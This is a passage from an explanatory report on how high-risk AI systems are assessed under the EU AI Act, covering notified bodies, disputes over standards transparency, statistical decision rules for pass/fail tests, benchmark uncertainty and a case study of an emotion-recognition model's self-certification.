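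For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and includes the AI requirements in it. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this also applies when a product's AI has a use listed in Annex III. They added that high-risk AI inside a product does not automatically require a notified body. A manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. They also removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission must write the corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

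### Who designates the notified bodies

A company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own member state, which checks its competence and independence. Its designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. The European Parliament and Council introduced three sets of codes to describe them. AIP codes refer to AI in regulated products, AIB codes to biometric systems, and AIH codes to the underlying technology. The codes are meant to make an assessor that knows about medical devices also show that it understands the type of AI inside them.

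Bodies that already assess products can use a single application where the product law provides for one. Under certain conditions, they can also assess high-risk AI in those products under their existing designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI requirements for products take effect, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by the time manufacturers must comply. According to the regulation's preamble, member states have been slow to set up the system.

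When a system needs a third-party assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it, the Commission is responsible for that assessment before the system goes on sale. The AI Office supervises a system, for example, when companies in the same group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

### How an authority can challenge a system

Market surveillance authorities can rebut the presumption. They can demand a provider's documentation, its training and testing data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If they find that a system does not meet the requirements, they can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

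National authorities can also conclude that the standard itself is flawed. When an authority restricts a system and notifies the Commission and other countries, it must indicate whether the provider failed to meet the requirements or the harmonised standard has shortcomings. Under Article 82, an authority can act against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority found that the CV tool was rejecting most applicants who write in a second language, it could still pursue the matter even if the company proved that it had followed every clause of EN 18286.

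The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including many that AI developers build on their own general-purpose models. It can request information, carry out inspections and impose fines. When a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will do so and why, according to the European Parliament and Council.

A member state or the European Parliament can challenge the standard itself through a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Its decision could affect every provider that relies on the standard, unlike action against a single product.

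Authorities need expertise to use these powers. An authority that disputes a company's accuracy claim may have to obtain suitable data, repeat the tests and explain why the company's accuracy threshold was too low. Under internal control, the authority may also be the first outsider to examine the system, possibly after it has been used on thousands of people.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

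Because a cited standard has legal effects, critics want to know who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests among those drafting the standards.

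Its legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting of standards should be open too.

The European Commission disagreed, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the ruling on access does not extend to drafts and minutes. It said releasing those would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations whose members sell standards. The court did not decide this point. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in April 2026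 that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

There is little evidence about how much influence industry has. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates the committee, but the Commission's reply gives no separate figure for civil society, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also can't show who writes the most text or has time to attend every meeting. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

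Groups outside industry have a formal place in the process. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and it says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

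Money and time limit what these groups can do. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, which has to cover their work on all standards, not only those on AI. The Commission reports that EU funding mostly offsets the groups' costs, but acknowledges that they struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of specialised skills.

The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because companies that make AI systems could then not take part. This is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but it doesn't rule out naming them, since an expert could disclose an employer and carry on drafting.

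The Commission attached to its own answer a reply from CEN and CENELEC, which mainly described their rules. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work, though the public can comment during the enquiry. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. CEN and CENELEC said they had made unusual efforts to inform people about the AI standards, including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. But ETUC, which coordinates the newsletter, had to warn readers in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) that all ongoing projects were confidential and refer them to their national standards bodies for details.

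Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She publicised this request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The replies from the Commission and the standards bodies date from February, so they address the original complaint, not her suggestions.

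For now, a job applicant who wants to know why the drafters let providers choose their own test limits can ask to read the finished standard. But CEN and CENELEC's rules give the applicant no right to see the minutes or learn who argued for that choice.

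## How does a test result become a pass or a fail?

Suppose the company that makes the CV tool improves it and sets a new limit in its test plan of missing no more than 5% of suitable applicants. A laboratory runs the new version on 200 fresh CVs from suitable applicants, and it misses six of them, or 3%. That is within the limit, but another 200 CVs might have produced three misses or eleven, and the test plan has no rule for allowing for that variation.

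To decide whether a system passes, a tester has to name a property, choose a metric for it, assemble a test set, calculate an estimate, work out its uncertainty and apply a decision rule. Standards help a lot with the early steps but much less with the decision rule.

### From a property to a number

The property here is the ability to tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), the specification numbered TS 4213, defines several metrics for it. They give the old version of the tool quite different scores on the laboratory's original test of 2,000 CVs:

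| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 1,820 / 2,000 | 91% |
| Specificity | Share of unsuitable applicants rejected | 1,730 / 1,800 | 96% |
| Precision | Share of those marked suitable who were suitable | 90 / 160 | 56% |
| Recall | Share of suitable applicants found | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 180 / 360 | 50% |

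ISO/IEC leave the choice to the tester because it depends on how the system will be used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses hiring as an example in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One business might want high recall so that it doesn't overlook strong candidates, while another might want high precision to filter out weak ones.

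The scores also depend on the "ground truth", the answers that the tester treats as correct. ISO/IEC suggest checking how far the people who label the data agree, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Suppose two recruiters each call 10% of CVs suitable and agree on 90% of all CVs. They would agree on 82% if they chose at random in those proportions, so kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

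TS 4213 requires that test data not overlap with training data, that developers not use information from the test set to tune the model, and that every model in a comparison face the same test. Overlap can be subtle. ISO/IEC give the example of a model that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both training and test data, the model can score well by recognising the voice. In another example, all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, so a model can tell them apart by sharpness alone.

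However, the specification only recommends that test data represent the system's intended use. A laboratory could test a tool for hiring warehouse workers on office workers' CVs without breaking a requirement. ISO/IEC's five-step process also ends when the tester generates the results, with no step for deciding whether they are good enough.

The 2022 edition is still in force. Its successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered as a draft in May and has gone to ISO's members for comment. It extends the methods to systems that predict quantities, group similar items or recommend things. The European standard on accuracy and robustness, EN 18229-2, is also still a draft. The Serbian standards body closed its comment period in January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025).

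### Robustness, biometrics and software testing

A good score on ordinary data doesn't show how a system reacts when the data change slightly. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers this property, called robustness, for neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. A tester might prove that a road-sign reader gives the same answer for every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 2%. There is no sampling error inside that region, but the tester has to choose the region, and a sign covered in snow probably lies outside it.

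Biometric testing has a longer history. ISO/IEC 19795-1, now in its 2021 edition, distinguishes false matches, where a system mistakes two people for the same person, from false non-matches, where it fails to recognise that two samples come from the same person. If an operator requires a closer resemblance, false matches fall and false non-matches rise, so either rate means little without the other. The standard also describes three kinds of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs stored samples through the algorithm, a scenario evaluation has volunteers use the whole system in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation measures the system in real use. Part 10 of the series, published in 2024, covers differences in performance between demographic groups.

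ISO/IEC 42119 is the most general of these series. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. It mainly covers how testers plan, design and document their work, so two laboratories could both follow it and still choose different metrics.

### What a benchmark score estimates

Language models raise a further problem, because a benchmark's questions usually stand in for a much larger set that the model might face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents on such tests in early 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises AI 800-3, which covers the statistics.

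AI 800-3 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference affects how much a tester gains by asking each question several times. For *n* questions asked *k* times each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalised accuracy, is roughly:

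*B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*)

*B* measures how much performance differs between questions, and *W* measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary. Repeating the questions reduces only the *W* term. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the *B* term drops out.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions. If it always gets the same 80 right, repeating the test leaves the standard error for generalised accuracy at about 4 percentage points. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each question right, asking each one ten times cuts the standard error to about 1.3 points.

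Real models fall between these extremes. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that a set of them averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. These models were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. NIST also found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who looked only at benchmark accuracy might pay extra for a difference that would not carry over to new questions.

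NIST favours generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They often give narrower confidence intervals but rely on more assumptions.

If test questions were in a model's training data, no statistical technique can correct the resulting score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on unseen data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

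The wording of the prompts also affects the result. The International Network points out that an evaluator may need to adjust the prompts for a model to find the most it can do, but should copy the conditions of real use to measure typical performance. A conformity test usually needs the second approach, because the employer won't have an expert to rewrite every prompt. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) goes further, with a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around one organisation's goals. That organisation may learn more from a tailored test, but other buyers will find it harder to compare the result with those of other tests.

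### Why 3% may not satisfy a 5% limit

The CV tool missed six of 200 suitable applicants. Suppose those 200 are a random sample of the suitable people who will apply, and the tool has the same probability *p* of missing each one. The binomial formula gives the chance of any number of misses. If *p* were 5.8%, six or fewer misses would occur only about one time in 20, so statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound. The best estimate of *p* is 3%, but the laboratory can't rule out a true rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence.

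Engineers who test scales and voltmeters have long dealt with this problem. Their guide, JCGM 106, appears in the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) and forms part of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement*. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value that nobody can observe, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. Any gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

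Under the simplest decision rule, which has no guard band, the laboratory accepts the tool if it misses at most 5% of the sample, or ten of the 200. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. When a measurement falls very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%.

Simple acceptance can work well when the measurement is precise enough. In one example from legal metrology, inspectors use it only if the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard uncertainty, is no more than a third of the largest error they allow. For the CV tool, the expanded uncertainty is about 2.4 percentage points, almost half of the 5% limit. To meet the inspectors' rule, a laboratory would need about 420 suitable CVs instead of 200.

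Under guarded acceptance, the laboratory sets a stricter acceptance limit. A common choice is a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty. If measurement errors follow a normal curve, this keeps the chance of accepting a bad item to 2.3% or less. The normal curve fits poorly when there are few misses, so using the binomial formula directly is safer. With that formula, at 95% confidence, the laboratory can accept at most four misses in 200.

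| True miss rate | Chance of passing with at most 10 misses | Chance of passing with at most 4 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3% | 96% | 28% |
| 4% | 82% | 10% |
| 5% | 58% | 3% |
| 6% | 34% | Under 1% |
| 8% | 7% | Under 1% |

Under the lenient rule, a tool whose true miss rate of 6% exceeds the limit still passes about one time in three. The risk of accepting a bad item is called the consumer's risk. The strict rule almost removes it, but fails a tool with a true miss rate of 3%, comfortably within the limit, 72% of the time. The risk of rejecting a good item is called the producer's risk. For a given test, moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk only by increasing the other.

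A larger test can reduce both. With 2,000 suitable CVs, the strict rule would allow about 83 misses, or just over 4%, and a tool with a true miss rate of 3% would nearly always pass. But somebody would have to pay experienced recruiters to find and label ten times as many suitable CVs.

Who should get the benefit of the doubt is a policy decision. The guide's speeding example favours the motorist. If a radar has a 2% standard uncertainty, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should act only at about 107 km/h. Regulators could treat a CV tool as leniently, or they could require its maker to prove that it meets the limit. The term "consumer's risk" is slightly misleading here, because the employer buys the tool but much of the harm falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects.

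The meaning of a pass also depends on which tools take the test. Suppose 80 of 100 tools have a true miss rate of 3% and the other 20 are bad, with a rate of 6%. Under the lenient rule, about 8% of the tools that pass will be bad. If 80 of the 100 are bad instead, the figure rises to about 59% with the same test. Estimating the consumer's risk accurately therefore requires some knowledge of the market as well as the test.

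Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If a company can draw a new sample after each failure, a tool with a true rate of 6% has a 71% chance of passing the lenient test within three attempts. A decision rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, and the laboratory should report every attempt.

These calculations account only for chance. JCGM 106 assumes that the tester has already corrected for known systematic errors, which here could include recruiters' bias towards people like themselves. A wider guard band would not correct the labels those recruiters gave. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require laboratories to distinguish between errors caused by noisy data, the model and variation in the evaluation.

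### What a perfect score can show

Suppose that the improved tool misses nobody. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting one applicant right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting *n* applicants right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the laboratory needs enough cases to make a perfect score unlikely at that rate:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

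Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The answer is 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. As a shortcut, testers divide three by the limit, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This "rule of three" gives 60, 300 and 3,000.

A test of 59 cases takes little work, but it is hard on producers because a single miss means failure. A tool with a true miss rate of 1%, far below the limit, would fail about 45% of the time.

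The same formula shows that a test may provide little evidence about small groups. Suppose that 20 of the 200 suitable applicants write in a second language and the tool finds all 20. The upper bound on its miss rate for that group is still 14%, and a single miss would raise it to about 22%. With no misses among ten such applicants, the bound is 26%, and with none among five it is 45%. A company could truthfully report that it found no errors in any minority group and still have very weak evidence that the tool works for those groups.

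To show a rate below 5% for second-language writers, the laboratory needs CVs from at least 59 suitable applicants in that group. If one in ten CVs comes from a suitable applicant, and one in ten of those applicants writes in a second language, the laboratory would need to collect about 5,900 CVs at random to find 59. It can save money by seeking out more CVs from the group, but it must then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

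Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If the tool has a true miss rate of 5% for each of ten separate groups, and the laboratory tests 59 people from each, there is a 39% chance that at least one group will get a perfect score. TS 4213 covers corrections for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten groups, which raises the minimum from 59 cases per group to 104.

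### AILuminate and relative grades

Some benchmarks turn their scores into grades. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. MLCommons prepared 24,000 prompts, published half for practice and kept half hidden for official tests. An assessment standard defines what counts as an unsafe answer, and a group of AI models applies it to each response.

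An automated judge makes it affordable to mark thousands of answers, but when the system being tested rarely fails, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the system's. For example, if a chatbot gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of prompts, and the judge caught 90% of unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, the measured rate would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers would be safe.

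A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. This recovers the true rate of 0.5%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.2%, the same measurement implies a true rate of less than 0.3%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily mark.

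AILuminate has five grades. The top grade has a fixed limit, while the other four depend on a reference system that MLCommons built from small, openly available models.

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | From half to one and a half times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference system's share |
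| Poor | More than three times the reference system's share |

A buyer who wants strong evidence needs a guard band even with the fixed limit. In an official test of 12,000 prompts, 11 unsafe answers would be a rate of 0.09%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 0.15%. To show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a chatbot could give at most six unsafe answers. Each hazard has only 1,000 prompts on average, so even a perfect score on one hazard can't show a rate below 0.3%. These bounds apply to prompts like those in the test. They don't measure how often ordinary users will see an unsafe answer, because few people use chatbots mainly to ask such questions.

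The problem with the relative grades is that they depend on the reference system. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1.8% of the prompts. If the reference system's rate is 2%, the chatbot is "good". If MLCommons later adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the same answers earn a "fair". Against a weaker reference with a rate of 4%, they would have earned a "very good". If the reference system's rate were 10%, a chatbot could give unsafe answers to 15% of the prompts and still be "good".

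Relative grades are still useful for comparing products, particularly when nobody knows what level of safety developers can achieve. They also let a benchmark become more demanding as models improve. But because "at least good" is a relative grade, a bank that wants its contract to fix how many unsafe answers it will accept would have to set its own limit on their share and specify the versions of the prompts and the judge.

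## What did one full assessment of an AI system find?

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took an AI system that had failed an assessment, improved it until it passed, and published the figures in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The system guesses people's emotions from photographs of their faces. The researchers were both the developers and the assessors, since they rebuilt the system, set its pass marks, ran the tests and judged the results.

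The original system is part of RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam photographs their face. Software called EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

### The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports the ratings for RIOT, which come from the researchers' first attempt at an assessment. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The catalogue is a long, structured questionnaire for developers and assessors, not a standard from a recognised body. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) divides it into six dimensions.

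| Dimension | What the assessor examines | Risk in RIOT |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the system treats some people unjustifiably worse | Medium |
| Autonomy and control | Whether people keep enough control over the system and their own choices | Medium |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand the results | Low |
| Reliability | Whether the outputs are correct, robust and realistic about uncertainty | Medium |
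| Safety and security | Whether the system could cause accidents or fall to an attack | Low |
| Data protection | Whether personal data and trade secrets are safe | Medium |

An assessor can skip any dimension that is rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because if a system's mistakes did not matter, its owner could replace it with random outputs. For each remaining dimension, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives that are measurable where possible, documents the measures taken and argues that they are sufficient. The assessor then weighs the dimensions against one another.

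RIOT therefore needed an assessment in four dimensions, but Autischer and colleagues examined only reliability and fairness because they had limited time and mainly wanted to study the process. Leaving out data protection mattered because their fairness tests involved labelling photographs of faces by race, gender and age.

### What the documents showed

In their 2025 attempt, the researchers worked mainly from public material, including code, articles and a TED talk. EmoPy's developers had moved on to other projects, but the lead developer answered some questions. Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was EmoPy's standard one.

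The assessors concluded that the system performed well enough for its purpose and that they could certify its reliability if its testing and documentation improved. They concluded that they could not certify its fairness, because nobody had defined the groups at risk, chosen a measure of fairness or properly analysed possible bias.

Autischer and colleagues also noticed that the catalogue's questions never deal directly with code, and that documents alone might be enough for a certificate. That suits companies with trade secrets, but it makes the assessor depend on what the developers chose to measure and write down. Poretschkin and colleagues do require test reports for some measures, and they say an assessment gives more assurance if an independent expert runs the tests.

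### What testing added

For the 2026 study, the researchers rebuilt EmoPy's model so they could test and change it. This baseline classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, and always answering "calm" would have scored about 31% on the larger of the two datasets.

The model's average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the emotion it chose, was only about 27%. Giving all four emotions the same probability would have produced a figure of 25%.

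They also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is zero when one emotion has all the probability. With four emotions, its maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386, when each has a probability of 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so for a typical face the model gave the four emotions almost equal probabilities. The emotion it ranked highest was still correct more than half the time.

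The accuracy figures did not reveal this because they measure how often the model's first choice was right, not how narrowly it beat the others. A careful reader could have noticed that the documents gave no figure for uncertainty, but only a test could supply one.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the baseline was not dependable. That may be too harsh, since a model that is right 54% of the time and reports 27% confidence is underconfident. The cause could be the training method, which rewarded the right pattern among the model's four outputs and ignored their size. Suppose the output for surprise is 0.1 and the others are zero. The usual conversion into probabilities, called softmax, gives:

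*e*<sup>0.1</sup> / (*e*<sup>0.1</sup> + 3) ≈ 27%

Multiplying every output by 24 would raise the confidence to 79% without changing any answers. This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers don't say how they calculated confidence. Whatever the cause, the confidence figures would have misled anyone who used them to decide when to trust the system.

It is also unclear whether the original model had the same problem. The rebuilt baseline has about 1,700 adjustable parameters, while the original had 15,640, according to the 2025 paper. The researchers treated the two as equivalent but acknowledged that they might behave differently in some cases.

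### The improved system

The researchers built a larger network, with over 300,000 parameters, and chose a training method that penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability. They added a third dataset, bringing the total to 23,630 images, and made altered copies of images to imitate poor lighting, blur, hair and head coverings. They also halved the number of calm faces to balance the emotions in the data.

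The original data contained no demographic information, so the researchers used another AI system, FairFace, to label the photographs with estimated race, gender and age. Their fairness results therefore depend partly on how accurate those estimates were.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 68.19% |
| Female faces | 69.78% |
| Male faces | 66.22% |
| Caucasian faces | Nearly 70% |
| Asian faces | 67% |
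| African-American faces | 62% |
| People under 70 | Over 68% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |
| Images with other alterations | Over 66% |

The new model is probably better than the baseline, but the two were evaluated on different images, so some of the rise from 54% to 68% may reflect how difficult the images were. The 54% comes from validation images in two datasets, and the 68% from test images in a collection with an extra dataset and fewer calm faces.

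Autischer and colleagues completed the questionnaire again for the new model and judged that it satisfied the catalogue's requirements for both reliability and fairness.

### Who chose the pass marks?

The pass mark for reliability was 60% accuracy, a figure that did not come from the catalogue. Like the drafters of EN 18286, Poretschkin and colleagues leave the thresholds to the user, who has to justify them for the system's context. As an example, they cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends that translation software score at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

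The researchers chose the 60% pass mark themselves. They give no source or reason for it, and they don't say whether they chose it before seeing the results. The baseline would have passed at 50%, and the improved model would have failed at 70%.

The researchers could have based a justification on the installation itself. If the film reads a visitor's face three times and the errors are independent, all three readings will be right for only about one visitor in three. They could have asked visitors whether the film still made sense when it misread their emotions.

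The fairness limits are even less clear. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the researchers call acceptable without saying what gap would have been too large. The model misread African-American faces about a quarter more often than Caucasian ones. That difference might be tolerable in an art installation, but the catalogue requires a justification.

Waxnegger and Kowald work at Know Center, an Austrian research company that awards its own seal for trustworthy AI under the rules in its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026). The company therefore has an interest in showing that assessments are useful. But the researchers published the weak results along with the good ones, so readers can disagree with their verdict.

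### How the intended purpose excused the weakest results

The model's accuracy on faces of people aged 70 or over was about 46%, well below the 60% pass mark and more than 22 points below its accuracy for younger people. The estimate may be imprecise, since 26 correct answers out of only 57 would produce it.

Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people. They argued that older people are not the installation's main audience, but said that developers would need to fix the problem before certification for other uses. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a misread face in RIOT only sends the film in the wrong direction. But older people visit exhibitions too, and the researchers did not exclude them from the intended purpose.

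Poretschkin and colleagues list age among the typical grounds for discrimination, and they count worse performance for one group as a possible form of it. Under their method, missing a target does not automatically mean failure, but the assessor must record the miss and weigh the remaining risk. The researchers reported the problem with older faces in their results, but in their verdict they called the gaps acceptable "across all tested categories" and discussed only gender and race. Someone who read only the verdict would not learn about the problem. A pass with a stated restriction on age would have been more informative.

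Accuracy on blurred images was also below 60%. The researchers accepted this because whoever installs the system can control the camera. This justification is stronger than the one for older visitors, since a venue can't control its visitors' ages, but it depends on someone telling the venue to check the camera's focus.

### Is a more confident model more reliable?

The improved model's average confidence was 78.7%, up from 27%, and its entropy fell to 0.53. These changes show only that the model now assigns more probability to one answer, which it can do even when that answer is wrong. The researchers treated both as evidence of reliability.

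Confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. If the 78.7% confidence and the 68.19% accuracy come from the same test images, the model is overconfident by about 10.5 percentage points on average.

The researchers don't say which images they used to measure confidence. The model's accuracy on its training images was 78.75%, almost exactly the same as its average confidence. This may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have measured confidence on the training images too. If they did, the confidence figure is weak evidence of how the model handles new faces.

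Even if average confidence matched accuracy, the model could still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model's confidence is 98% on half its answers and 60% on the other half, but 79% of the answers in each half are correct. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but each confidence figure is off by 19 percentage points.

Expected calibration error, one of the measures Poretschkin and colleagues recommend, would detect this. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. The result in this example is 19 points. For the emotion model it would be at least 10.5 points if both published figures came from the test images, because the weighted average of the gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap.

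The catalogue calls for at least one calibration measure, with a target range and a test on unseen data, unless the developer justifies doing without an uncertainty estimate. It also includes a warning that neural networks often report high confidence when they are badly wrong. Autischer and colleagues report no calibration measure. Their testing found a problem with the baseline's confidence, but they then accepted a higher confidence figure without showing that it was more accurate.

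### What the researchers concluded

Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue most useful as a guide to development. Its questions led them to look for demographic data, test under more conditions and redesign the model, and they produced much of the documentation as they worked. They recommend combining documents with technical testing, since each can reveal things the other does not. The study supports this recommendation despite the flaws in the verdict, because the second assessment produced figures for older faces, blurred images and confidence that the first lacked.

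The researchers say that passing their assessment does not mean a system complies with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the conformity assessment that the law requires, which may involve a notified body for a biometric system like this one. A provider would also have to meet the Act's other requirements, and would first have to check that the system's use was legal. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The researchers suggest that the next study assess a model that a company uses.

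### Trials with outside assessors

A Canadian trial examined a commercial system, the automated lending of the bank ATB Financial. The accounting firm EY carried it out under the supervision of the Standards Council of Canada, according to ION Analytics' *First independent certification of responsible AI launches*. The scheme's assessors score answers from 0 to 5 for maturity, which doesn't measure how often a system makes mistakes. The scheme's owner, the RAI Institute, reports that the trial achieved its objectives. The institute also says that it had helped the bank develop its responsible AI practices and chose the bank partly because it was well prepared, so the trial gives little idea of how an ordinary bank would do.

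*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a European pilot that separated the roles more clearly. It ran in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems. An Italian start-up supplied a chatbot that helps organisations write data protection assessments. A research institute in Luxembourg acted as the outside technical tester. Legal experts from the consortium running the pilot interpreted the remaining risk, so the start-up did not have the final say on whether its own test results were good enough.

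## What does an auditor check before certifying an organisation?

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 also separates the roles. The client runs its own management system, auditors from a certification body examine it, and someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify. Certification bodies have to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the extra rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certification bodies, lists the requirements of both standards side by side.

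The maker of the CV tool has a certificate from an accredited body. To get it, the company had to agree a scope, go through a two-stage audit and deal with whatever the auditors found.

### Agreeing the scope

The scope is the set of activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. It can be a single department of a larger organisation, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The client proposes the scope, but the certifier must check that it includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client also has to assess the risks from outside services the system depends on, such as a shared database. The maker of the CV tool could leave its payroll department out of the scope, but it would struggle to justify leaving out the team that labels CVs.

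The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, thinks that a new organisation may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures. Auditors could then check how the organisation plans to handle complaints, but they would have no record of past complaints to examine.

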